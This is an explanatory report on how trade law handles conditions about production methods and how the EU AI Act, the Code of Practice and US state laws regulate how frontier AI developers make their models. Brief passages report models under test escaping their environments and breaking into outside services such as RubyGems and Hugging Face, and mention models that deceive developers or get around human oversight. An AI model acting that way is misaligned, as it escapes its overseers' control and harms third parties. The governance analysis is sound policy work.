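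The EU treated the outcome as a partial victory. In *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2025* (2025), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU welcomed the outcome as confirmation that its legal framework complies with WTO rules if it makes certain changes. The document list in WTO Center's *European Union and Certain Member States* shows that the EU was still reporting on its progress with Malaysia's case in October 2025. An analysis from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, concludes that future climate measures are now less likely to fail if a government can show a rational basis for them. It adds that the findings on delay will probably cause the EU more trouble, since its regulations often run late.

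Under the palm-oil measure, importers could still bring the fuel into Europe and sell it, and both panels rejected the claim that the EU had restricted imports. The turtle case is therefore the better authority for an actual ban. Together, the cases show that the premise is false as a statement of law. Countries can refuse goods because of how they were made, but they have to apply the condition fairly and give foreign producers a realistic way to meet it.

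### Whether the law should distinguish products from processes

Some scholars think the tuna panels misread the treaty. Howse and Regan (2000), in *The Product/Process Distinction*, point out that Article III covers rules "affecting" the sale of products, and a rule on fishing methods affects sales of tuna. They imagine a country where shops may sell dolphin-safe tuna on any day but other tuna only on Thursdays. The same condition applies to foreign and domestic tuna, so the country does not treat imports worse, even if all tuna counts as one product.

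Howse and Regan defend only some production rules. They distinguish a rule about how a boat caught a particular shipment, which applies equally to everyone, from a rule about which country the shipment came from. They consider the second kind discriminatory on its face, so it needs a justification under Article XX. Steve Charnovitz, who in a 2002 article called the illegality of production rules a myth, made a similar distinction between standards for how a producer makes a good and standards for a foreign government's policies. He thought the latter harder to justify.

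Defenders of the distinction worry about where such rules would stop. The trade lawyer John Jackson warned that if a country may refuse tuna because of the nets used to catch it, it could also refuse shirts because the workers had a low minimum wage or short holidays, and poor countries would lose much of their advantage in trade. A test based on the physical product gives judges a clear line. Howse and Regan concede that production rules may be protectionist more often than product rules, particularly when a country extends its labour laws to imports, but they would have judges look for protectionism in each case.

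The turtle ruling made this dispute less important in practice, because a country can now win under Article XX even if it loses under Article III. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which country has to justify what. On Howse and Regan's view, the complaining country must first show discrimination, whereas on the traditional view any refusal of imports based on production methods is suspect and the importing country has to defend it.

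### Four ways to check a foreign producer

Four current measures show what governments do when the product itself cannot tell them how the producer made it.

| Measure | What it requires | How officials check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon border charge | Importers of goods such as steel, cement and aluminium pay for emissions from production, minus any carbon price paid abroad | Verified data from the plant, or default values | In full effect since January 2026; importers can buy the certificates from February 2027 |
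| EU deforestation regulation | Cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood must not come from land deforested after 2020 | Importers supply the coordinates of each plot, and officials check a sample | Due to apply from 30 December 2026 |
| EU forced-labour regulation | Nobody may sell goods made with forced labour at any stage | Officials investigate individual cases and must prove the violation | Applies from December 2027 |
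| US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | Importers may not bring in goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region | Customs officers presume forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise | In force since June 2022 |

The deforestation regulation relies on evidence from outside the product, since inspecting beef does not reveal where the cow grazed. Satellite images show whether the pasture was forest in 2020. The regulation has still been difficult to put into practice. The EU twice postponed it by a year, and EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission was still settling which products it covered. In late October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) gave 30 December as the starting date.

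Under its carbon charge, the EU assigns a default emissions value to any steel plant that provides no verified figures, and sets it high enough that cleaner plants have a reason to disclose their own. The American Uyghur law goes further by putting the whole burden of proof on the importer. This keeps out goods from Xinjiang, where independent auditors cannot work freely and the lack of evidence would protect factories under an ordinary rule. The EU's forced labour rule puts the burden on the authorities instead, which is fairer to an innocent exporter but much less useful against a government that blocks inspections.

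Under all four measures, exporters may be able to comply without any change in how goods are made. Suppose a country produces 100,000 tonnes of palm oil a year, 30,000 of them on old plantations that meet Europe's condition, and Europe buys 20,000. Exporters can send Europe oil from the old plantations and sell the rest elsewhere, and no grower has to stop clearing forest. If Europe bought 50,000 tonnes, growers would have to supply another 20,000 tonnes that met the condition. A condition on individual shipments therefore changes production only if buyers in the strict market want more than the producers who already comply can supply.

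A condition on the whole country prevents this reshuffling. That is one argument for the harsher form of the American shrimp ban, which refused even turtle-safe shrimp from countries without a turtle-protection programme. But such a condition also penalises careful producers for their neighbours' conduct.

### The ozone treaty's unused clause

The drafters of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, foresaw the problem of production methods that are not visible in the finished product. The treaty banned trade with non-members in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, and later in goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. Another clause required members to decide within five years of the treaty's entry into force whether they could also restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them. This clause was aimed mainly at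 electronics, because manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent.

In 1993 the members decided that such restrictions were not feasible. The solvent evaporates and leaves little or nothing for a customs officer to find, and electronic parts pass through many countries before they reach a shop. The restrictions were also becoming less necessary, because China, India and South Korea had all joined by 1992 and few important manufacturers remained outside. The clause may still have helped as a threat, since a country that stayed out could not be sure its electronics exports would escape restrictions. But the trade rules that members enforced covered a chemical and products that contained it.

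### California's pork rule

American states face a similar question when they regulate goods from one another. In 2018 California voters passed Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in less than 24 square feet each. It also covers eggs and veal. California eats about 13% of the country's pork but raises almost none of it, so nearly all the pig farms affected are in other states.

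In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let the law stand. The producers argued that a state may not pass laws that in practice control how people farm elsewhere, and all nine justices rejected a general rule to that effect. A narrower claim, that the law's burden on trade outweighed its local benefits, failed by five votes to four. The producers did not claim that California favoured its own farmers, and, as in the WTO cases, the production rule survived because it applied to local and outside producers alike.

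Some out-of-state producers did change. Hormel announced in 2020 that it would comply, and Tyson's chief executive told investors in 2021 that the company could supply California while also running other programmes. The industry said in its complaint that about 28% of producers had already moved to some form of group housing for sows, though much of it would not have met California's standard. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that the covered cuts cost about 20% more in California during the first months of enforcement, which suggests producers were receiving a premium for the extra space.

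The share of US hens kept cage-free rose from roughly 10% in the mid-2010s to about 40% in 2024. Proposition 12 did not cause all of this increase, because other states had passed similar laws and restaurant and supermarket chains had promised to buy cage-free eggs.

Tyson had to choose whether to make one version of a product or two. Pork companies can raise the pigs for California in separate barns, so whether they apply the state's rule to their other pigs depends on how much it costs to keep two kinds of barn.

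### A proposal to certify countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an import condition for AI. States would set up an International AI Organization to write minimum safety standards and certify countries, rather than companies, that had adopted the standards in law and could enforce them. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to those countries.

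National regulators would inspect AI companies. Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a certified country should license the development of models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed companies would have to show that their systems were secure. An international inspectorate might leak trade secrets to rivals, so the countries with leading developers would oversee those companies themselves. Smaller states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

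The proposal also tries to solve the free-rider problem in enforcement by requiring a country to write the import and export restrictions into its own law before it can receive certification. Punishment for breaking the agreement would then be automatic, so governments would need political will to stop it rather than, as is normal, to impose it.

Aviation is the closest precedent. The US regulator assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and can bar the airlines of countries that do not. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but caution that its effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

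Certifying countries has an advantage for practices that outsiders cannot see, such as the security of model weights, because the developer's own government can send inspectors. An uncertified country would also risk losing sales of its other AI products even if its most dangerous model never went on sale, a penalty that conditions on individual products cannot impose.

The approach also has a weakness seen in labour rights. Greenhill and colleagues found that countries' labour laws followed the standards of the countries they exported to more closely than their labour practices did. A government could similarly pass a model AI law to obtain certification and then enforce it weakly. Trager and colleagues would therefore assess results as well as laws, as the anti-money-laundering body does. The assessors would still depend heavily on what the national regulator chose to show them.

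### Whether the condition would be legal

Howse and Regan would probably regard the proposed ban as discriminatory on its face, because it depends on the country an AI system comes from. It would need to be justified under Article XX or the similar exceptions for services. A WTO panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributed to it, how much it restricted trade, and whether a milder alternative was available. Trager and colleagues think the proposed ban would qualify, and they expect a ban based on internationally agreed standards to pass if it actually reduces the risk.

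That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If officials cannot tell which goods involve uncertified AI, the ban will disrupt trade but do little for safety, and a panel could reject it for that reason. A government could instead rely on the treaties' security exceptions, which let it take any action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Losing a case would also have weaker consequences than it once did. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing.

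### Finding the AI in a supply chain

The proposal would require any AI used in developing a product to come from a certified country. This is easy to check for a chatbot subscription, because the customer knows which company runs the model, but much harder for a car. One supplier may have used a model to write the brake software, another to design a bracket, and a third to translate its invoices. The finished work may not show whether it came from a certified model, an uncertified one, or a human engineer.

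A strict rule against any use of uncertified models in making a product would catch almost every product with many suppliers. Suppose a product has 50 suppliers, and each has a 5% chance of having used an uncertified model. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them did is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, so about 92% of such products would break the rule. Officials would have to limit the rule to important uses, such as software that controls the product, and rely on suppliers' declarations.

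None of the four existing measures transfers easily to AI. Satellites can photograph a cleared forest, but a training run leaves no comparable public record. High default values work for steel because a tonne of it has an approximate carbon footprint, but nobody can put a standard figure on the danger of an undocumented model. A presumption like the one in the Uyghur law is more promising. Officials could treat any model as uncertified unless its developer proved where and how it was trained. This would work best for a few large products whose developers want market access enough to supply the proof, and poorly for small items such as brackets and invoices.

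### Services that cross no border post

Most frontier models reach foreign customers as a service. A user in Milan may send a request to a server in Virginia, and the answer does not pass through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to develop further to deal with it.

Trade law in some ways gives governments more room to set production rules for services than for goods. Governments routinely regulate the supplier of a service rather than the service itself, for example by requiring banks to hold capital. The General Agreement on Trade in Services, the services counterpart of the GATT, also guarantees equal treatment only in sectors where a country has promised it. Lawyers disagree about whether the promises countries made in the 1990s on computer services cover AI, and Trager and colleagues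 note that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all.

Enforcement is the larger problem, and the American response to online gambling shows one way to handle it. Antigua challenged American bans on remote betting, and in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body largely accepted that the bans protected public morals, but faulted the United States for appearing to exempt domestic horse racing. American officials could not stop a bet at the border, so Congress passed a law in 2006 targeting payments to gambling sites. A government could likewise forbid banks to process payments to an uncertified AI developer, or forbid local companies to buy from it.

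Large developers may also cooperate with regulators. When Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI itself blocked Italian users for about a month until it had made changes. Such cooperation depends on the developer wanting to stay in the market, and determined users can get around a block by hiding their location. The EU's AI Act avoids the need for a border check by attaching duties to the sale of a model.

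One training run normally serves every market, which helps the importing country. A palm-oil exporter can reshuffle shipments, and Tyson can put only some sows in bigger pens, but a developer cannot easily confine safer training to one group of customers. An import condition on training would therefore affect more of a company's output than Proposition 12 does, if the company decides to comply and the importing country can verify that it has.

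### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, which people anywhere can copy in minutes. A ban on such models would have little effect on private users, but it could bind hospitals, banks and cloud companies, because regulators can find them and revoke their licences. An inspector would still have to identify the model. A company can retrain a downloaded model on its own data, rename it and run it on its own computers, and the result may look like a domestic product.

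It is also unclear how a certifier should classify such a model. If a company in a certified country adapts weights from an uncertified country, the last stage of production took place under good rules, but the riskiest stage may not have. When a factory assembles foreign parts, trade officials usually settle the same question with rules about how much work must happen in a country for the product to count as made there. For AI safety, the original training probably matters more than the amount of later work, so certifiers would have to trace the weights back to their source.

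Banning a model also puts less pressure on developers that release their weights for free. A steelmaker shut out of the European market loses the revenue from its sales there. A developer that gives its weights away loses no sales directly, though it may lose customers for paid services based on the same model. The import condition would therefore put the most pressure on companies that keep their weights secret and sell access to their models.

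### Accepting different rules

The turtle case implies that an importing country should accept different foreign rules if they work as well as its own. Trager and colleagues leave room for this by letting governments choose how to implement the standards. Officials could compare turtle programmes by checking whether the nets let the animals escape, but AI regulators have no such agreed measure. One country might require outside testing before release, while another makes developers pay for any harm they cause. Nobody has enough experience of severe AI accidents to know which approach prevents more of them.

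The EU lost the palm-oil cases partly because its data were out of date and its certification procedure was inadequate. AI changes much faster than palm-oil production, so a review of a country's AI rules could be obsolete within a year or two. If the certifying body didn't keep its reviews up to date, an excluded country could bring much the same complaint as Malaysia did.

Certification by country can cover careless developers and exclude careful ones. The Appellate Body criticised the United States for refusing shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used the required methods. The obvious remedy is to let individual companies qualify by accepting direct inspection. Trager and colleagues consider a similar option, but think it would be controversial and might weaken the main scheme, since governments would have less reason to seek certification if their companies could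 trade without it.

Importing countries might try to use the panel's answer to Malaysia, that the risk is global and does not depend on where the crop grows, but this argument seems weaker for AI than it was for palm oil. Although a stolen model can also do harm anywhere, the risk of theft depends on how well a particular developer protects its weights.

### Retaliation

When the EU began charging airlines for carbon emissions in 2012, it included flights from outside Europe. China told its airlines not to comply, and the US Congress authorised the government to forbid American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. The scheme had survived a challenge in the EU's court, and no WTO panel had ruled against it.

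The deforestation regulation has run into similar pressure. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Indonesia’s WTO winning streak could threaten EUDR viability* (2025) reports that the EU promised the United States, in a trade agreement, to address American producers' concerns about the rules. The EU had always insisted that the rules would apply equally to every country. Palm-oil producers replied that any special treatment for the United States must extend to Indonesia and Malaysia, or the EU could expect more WTO cases. A lawful import condition can therefore become discriminatory if a powerful exporter is given a concession.

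For AI, the country most worth persuading may also be the hardest to threaten with an import ban. European fuel companies can replace palm oil with rapeseed oil, but a country that bans the best available models has fewer substitutes, and its own businesses lose out. Suppose companies in the strict market gain 100 a year from using a foreign model, while its developer earns a profit of 20 from them. A ban would cost the strict market five times as much as it cost the developer, so the developer's government might reasonably doubt that the ban would last.

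An importing country can offer a benefit for goods made to its standards, which is less provocative than threatening a ban. Switzerland charges lower tariffs on Indonesian palm oil if it is sustainable, under a 2018 agreement that Switzerland and its partners in the European Free Trade Association made with Indonesia. Oeschger and Bürgi Bonanomi explain that the oil must travel in tanks of no more than 22 tonnes so that officials can trace it. Countries generally charge no tariff on remote AI services, so they cannot offer a similar reduction.

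Access to advanced chips is a more valuable reward. Customs officers can count chips, so restrictions on them are more like the ozone treaty's ban on CFCs than its unused clause on circuit boards. But only countries that control part of the chip supply can offer or withhold access. The United States could use chips to press other countries to adopt its standards, but a group of importers without chip industries would have little leverage over it.

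## Laws that attach development duties to a model's sale or to its developer

Countries without a chip industry can still influence AI developers that want to reach their customers. The European Union does this without banning imports. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU, and most of these duties concern how the company made the model. The EU can fine companies that ignore them. Three American states have instead placed duties directly on large developers, and some of these apply even to models that a company never sells.

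### The EU's conditions for selling a model

The EU duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this includes any supply in the course of business, whether paid or free. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97*, lists downloads and online interfaces among the ways to place a model on the market. A San Francisco company that sells access to customers in Milan therefore has to comply. According to the Commission, developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

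Article 53 of the Act applies to general-purpose models of all kinds. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The table lists the main duties from the European Commission's *Article 53* and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, and shows whether each concerns the finished model or how the company makes and looks after it.

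| Duty | Article | What the developer must do | Product or making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 53 | Record how it trained and tested the model, with the results, and show this to the authorities on request | Making |
| Information for business users | 53 | Explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it | Product |
| Copyright policy | 53 | Respect the wishes of rightsholders who have opted out of data mining | Making |
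| Training summary | 53 | Publish a summary of what the model was trained on | Making |
| Evaluation | 55 | Test the model by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | Making |
| Risk mitigation | 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use | Both |
| Incident reports | 55 | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | Making |
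| Cybersecurity | 55 | Protect the model and the physical equipment that holds it | Making |

Only the duty to give information to business users is purely about the product. Incident reporting is the hardest duty to classify as "making", since many incidents happen after a sale, but no test of a model would reveal whether its developer had reported them. Developers that publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

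The copyright duty most explicitly covers work done abroad. The European Commission's *Recital 106* applies it to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. The stated aim is to prevent anyone from gaining an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards than the EU's own. A rule like this would make the foreign rival in the earlier factory example pay on the units it sold in the strict state, where it previously paid nothing.

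A developer that sells in the EU would probably bear the cost of compliance on its other sales too, because excluding opted-out works from the training data for Europe alone could require a second training run, the early forking that Siegmann and Anderljung describe. European developers would then be at a disadvantage only against companies that don't sell in the EU.

But the recital has limits. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) points out that the recital explicitly mentions only the copyright policy, one of the two copyright-related duties in Article 53. A recital can also help interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. Under another recital (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 108*), the AI Office is to monitor whether a developer has met its copyright duties without checking the training data work by work. The Office might therefore not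 notice if a company had an excellent policy but followed it badly.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity could mean many things, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code and use it to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Code is due to serve until formal European standards replace it.

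The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to models with systemic risk, and it turns Article 55 of the AI Act into something close to a frontier safety framework. A signatory writes a framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and gives the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has looked for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one.

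The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that signatories have also promised to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable.

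OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer appeared on the first list of signatories. Refusing does not release a company from Articles 53 and 55, but the Commission then has to judge that company's safety practices without an agreed standard.

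### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not punish anyone until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, get access to models in order to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with €20 billion in worldwide sales, the maximum is €600 million. If €3 billion of those sales came from the EU, at a profit of 20%, that fine would equal a year's European profits.

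The AI Office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August and says that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* says that the requests went to more than 30 companies. The Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, who may be its best source on practices that cannot be detected by examining a model.

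The summer's break-ins by models under test were a harder case. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, so the EU was asking about a production process on another continent.

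OpenAI had also not formally reported an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the EU's rules, but adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

The Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, about one for each company that received a request the following month. A panel of 60 outside experts can advise them (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen promised extra capacity for evaluating models by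 2027.

Access to a model also gives the Office limited evidence about how the company developed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, on how companies must provide access and how the Office appoints independent experts. Those experts can measure what a model can do, but for practices that leave no trace in the model, the Office depends on documents the company wrote and on the threat of a fine if they turn out to be false.

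### Models that are not on the market

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, lets its engineers use it from April, and sells it in the United States from July and in the EU from October. The Commission told Soares that the duties cover a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that view, the AI Office can ask in October about precautions the developer took in January. That leaves the question of whether the developer would have had any duties to the EU if it had cancelled the October launch.

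Each side can quote Recital 97 in its support. It says the duties should apply "once" a developer places a model on the market, and it exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. It excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

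The Commission's 2024 explanation partly resolves this by excluding models with systemic risk from the internal-use exemption. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, also argues for broad coverage. It addresses the objection that the Act refers to placing models on the market but uses "putting into service" only for complete AI systems. Apollo Research argues that a frontier company's internal model is normally part of such a system, with its own tools and permissions, and that recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, takes the narrower view that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

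Apollo Research's reply works best for use inside Europe. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use, or for the company's own use, in the Union. An unreleased model used by engineers in Dublin could therefore fall under the law, while one used only in San Francisco might not. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. That could cover an agent that maintains a chatbot's servers. Whether it covers a model used only to help train its successor is less clear, because the successor is the model that eventually goes on sale.

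The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not legally binding, although it will base its enforcement on them, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A developer that thinks the Commission has gone too far can ask the court to rule on the question.

The Act's exclusion for research and development makes testing even harder to regulate than ordinary internal use. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exclusion means the Act does not cover testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Article 55 supports the Commission by naming a model's development as a source of risk that companies must address, but it binds only providers of models that the Act covers. A break-in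 by a model already on sale in Europe is therefore easier to pursue than an identical break-in by an unreleased one. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

A developer can also sell a model elsewhere and keep it out of Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold an image-interpreting model from the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. Both decisions came before the Article 53 and 55 duties applied and probably had more to do with data-protection law, but they show that large companies will forgo European customers for a while if they dislike the rules.

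The Commission's strongest sanction, a recall, would not affect a developer that has not launched its model in the EU, and Europeans would remain exposed to anything the model did over the internet. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission would not say, however, which versions of the models were available in the EU.

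### State laws that start from the developer

Because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are based in California, the state can regulate them before they sell a model. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties. The law's requirements therefore depend on both the model and the company, somewhat as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended.

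A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

SB 53 covers internal deployment directly. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. These duties apply whether or not the company plans to sell the model, so the disagreement over how to read recital 97 does not arise.

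The law is less demanding about what a company must do. It requires no particular test or level of security. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but has little power over one that writes a weak framework and keeps to it. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and another category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk. The summer's break-ins, which involved data and malware, probably fell outside both categories.

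CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share the same core with California's law and the EU's Code: a published framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, but contains no whistleblower protections. Few frontier developers train their models in New York or Illinois, so these laws apply to them mainly because they do business there. In this respect, the two laws are closer to the EU's approach than California's law is.

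Illinois's law differs most from the other states' laws on outside checks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's bill required outside evaluation, but this was dropped because of fierce opposition, and California's legislators added a similar duty in July 2025 and then removed it. Both states now require a company to say only whether it used an outside evaluator. An audit requirement would do more than these laws' other provisions to let a foreign government rely on them, because auditors can examine internal controls and model-weight security that a foreign regulator would never see.

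The states' penalties are small beside the EU's. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. These laws probably work more through embarrassment than through fines, since a company that violates its published framework breaks a promise that customers, employees and journalists can read.

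### Washington's access before release

The federal government has no comparable statute, and the Trump administration has opposed state AI laws. Its position shifted somewhat after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House considered making companies prove that such models were safe before release, but the executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework, under which companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before launch. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

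The government also acted without consent on 12 June, when it used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from Mythos and a related model, Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

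An upcoming release triggers this arrangement, so federal testers can examine a finished model before anyone buys it. A European regulator has less chance to do this if the model launches in America first. But early access lets testers examine only the product, not how the company made it. The arrangement is also hard for other countries to copy, because most have no frontier developer to ask and it depends on the American government's power to block exports.

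### Which trigger reaches which practice

The table lists six of the practices discussed earlier that are production rules. The state laws share the last column, with individual states named where the laws differ.

| Practice | EU law, triggered by sale in the EU | State laws, triggered by the kind of developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Required for models with systemic risk | The company chooses its own tests and publishes its approach |
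| Third-party testing | Normally required under the Code | Disclosure in California and New York; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Weight security | "Adequate" protection required | The company sets and publishes its own measures |
| Internal-deployment controls | Disputed if the model is never on sale in the EU | Explicitly covered in California |
| Whistleblower protection | In the Code | In California but not in New York |
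| Commitments to pause | The AI Office can take a model off the EU market but not stop its training | None; the newer laws omit the shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047 |

The EU requires more of developers than California, which mostly requires them to write down their practices and follow them. But California has a stronger legal basis for regulating what developers do internally before a sale. A developer that sells in Europe from an office in California is subject to both laws, which together cover more than either does alone. A developer with no sales in Europe and no office in California is subject to neither, however dangerous its model.

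### Whether other jurisdictions have copied these duties

Outside the United States, few governments have followed the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Sixteen of the 20 had rules or policies on at least three of four matters: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction except the EU imposed a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it.

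The binding rules mostly apply to companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, which regulators already supervised for other reasons. This is roughly what the theory of process standards would predict. A government can easily check how a local bank uses a model, but it has little control over how a foreign company trained it. Most of the jurisdictions in the sample are also smaller markets than the EU, so a developer could leave them more easily.

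In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) expected the Act to spread less than the EU's data-protection law. He saw its influence in a Colorado statute and a Brazilian bill, but South Korea and Japan were avoiding its stricter parts. He argued that many countries lack the expertise to apply rules on general-purpose models, and that some would rather develop their own. A more hopeful opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, cites a survey of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of the companies that mentioned the Act in their disclosures were headquartered outside the EU. However, mentioning a law in a disclosure is weak evidence that a company follows it at home, let alone abroad, and most companies in a survey that large do not train frontier models.

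De facto spread may be more likely, though Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments about it. Christoph thinks developers can easily divide compliance by market, because they can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so separate versions for each market would cost too much and the Code becomes a worldwide baseline for its signatories. Each is probably right about different duties, since a developer can give business information only to European customers but cannot limit a test or better weight security to them.

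American states have copied each other much faster. New York signed its law three months after California, with late changes that made the two laws more alike, and Illinois followed in 2026. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills. CSIS observes that the strictest proposals failed and that those close to existing industry practice became law. A developer that has already written a framework for California spends little more when a second state requires much the same document. Congress relied on similar reasoning when it let other states copy California's car emissions limits.

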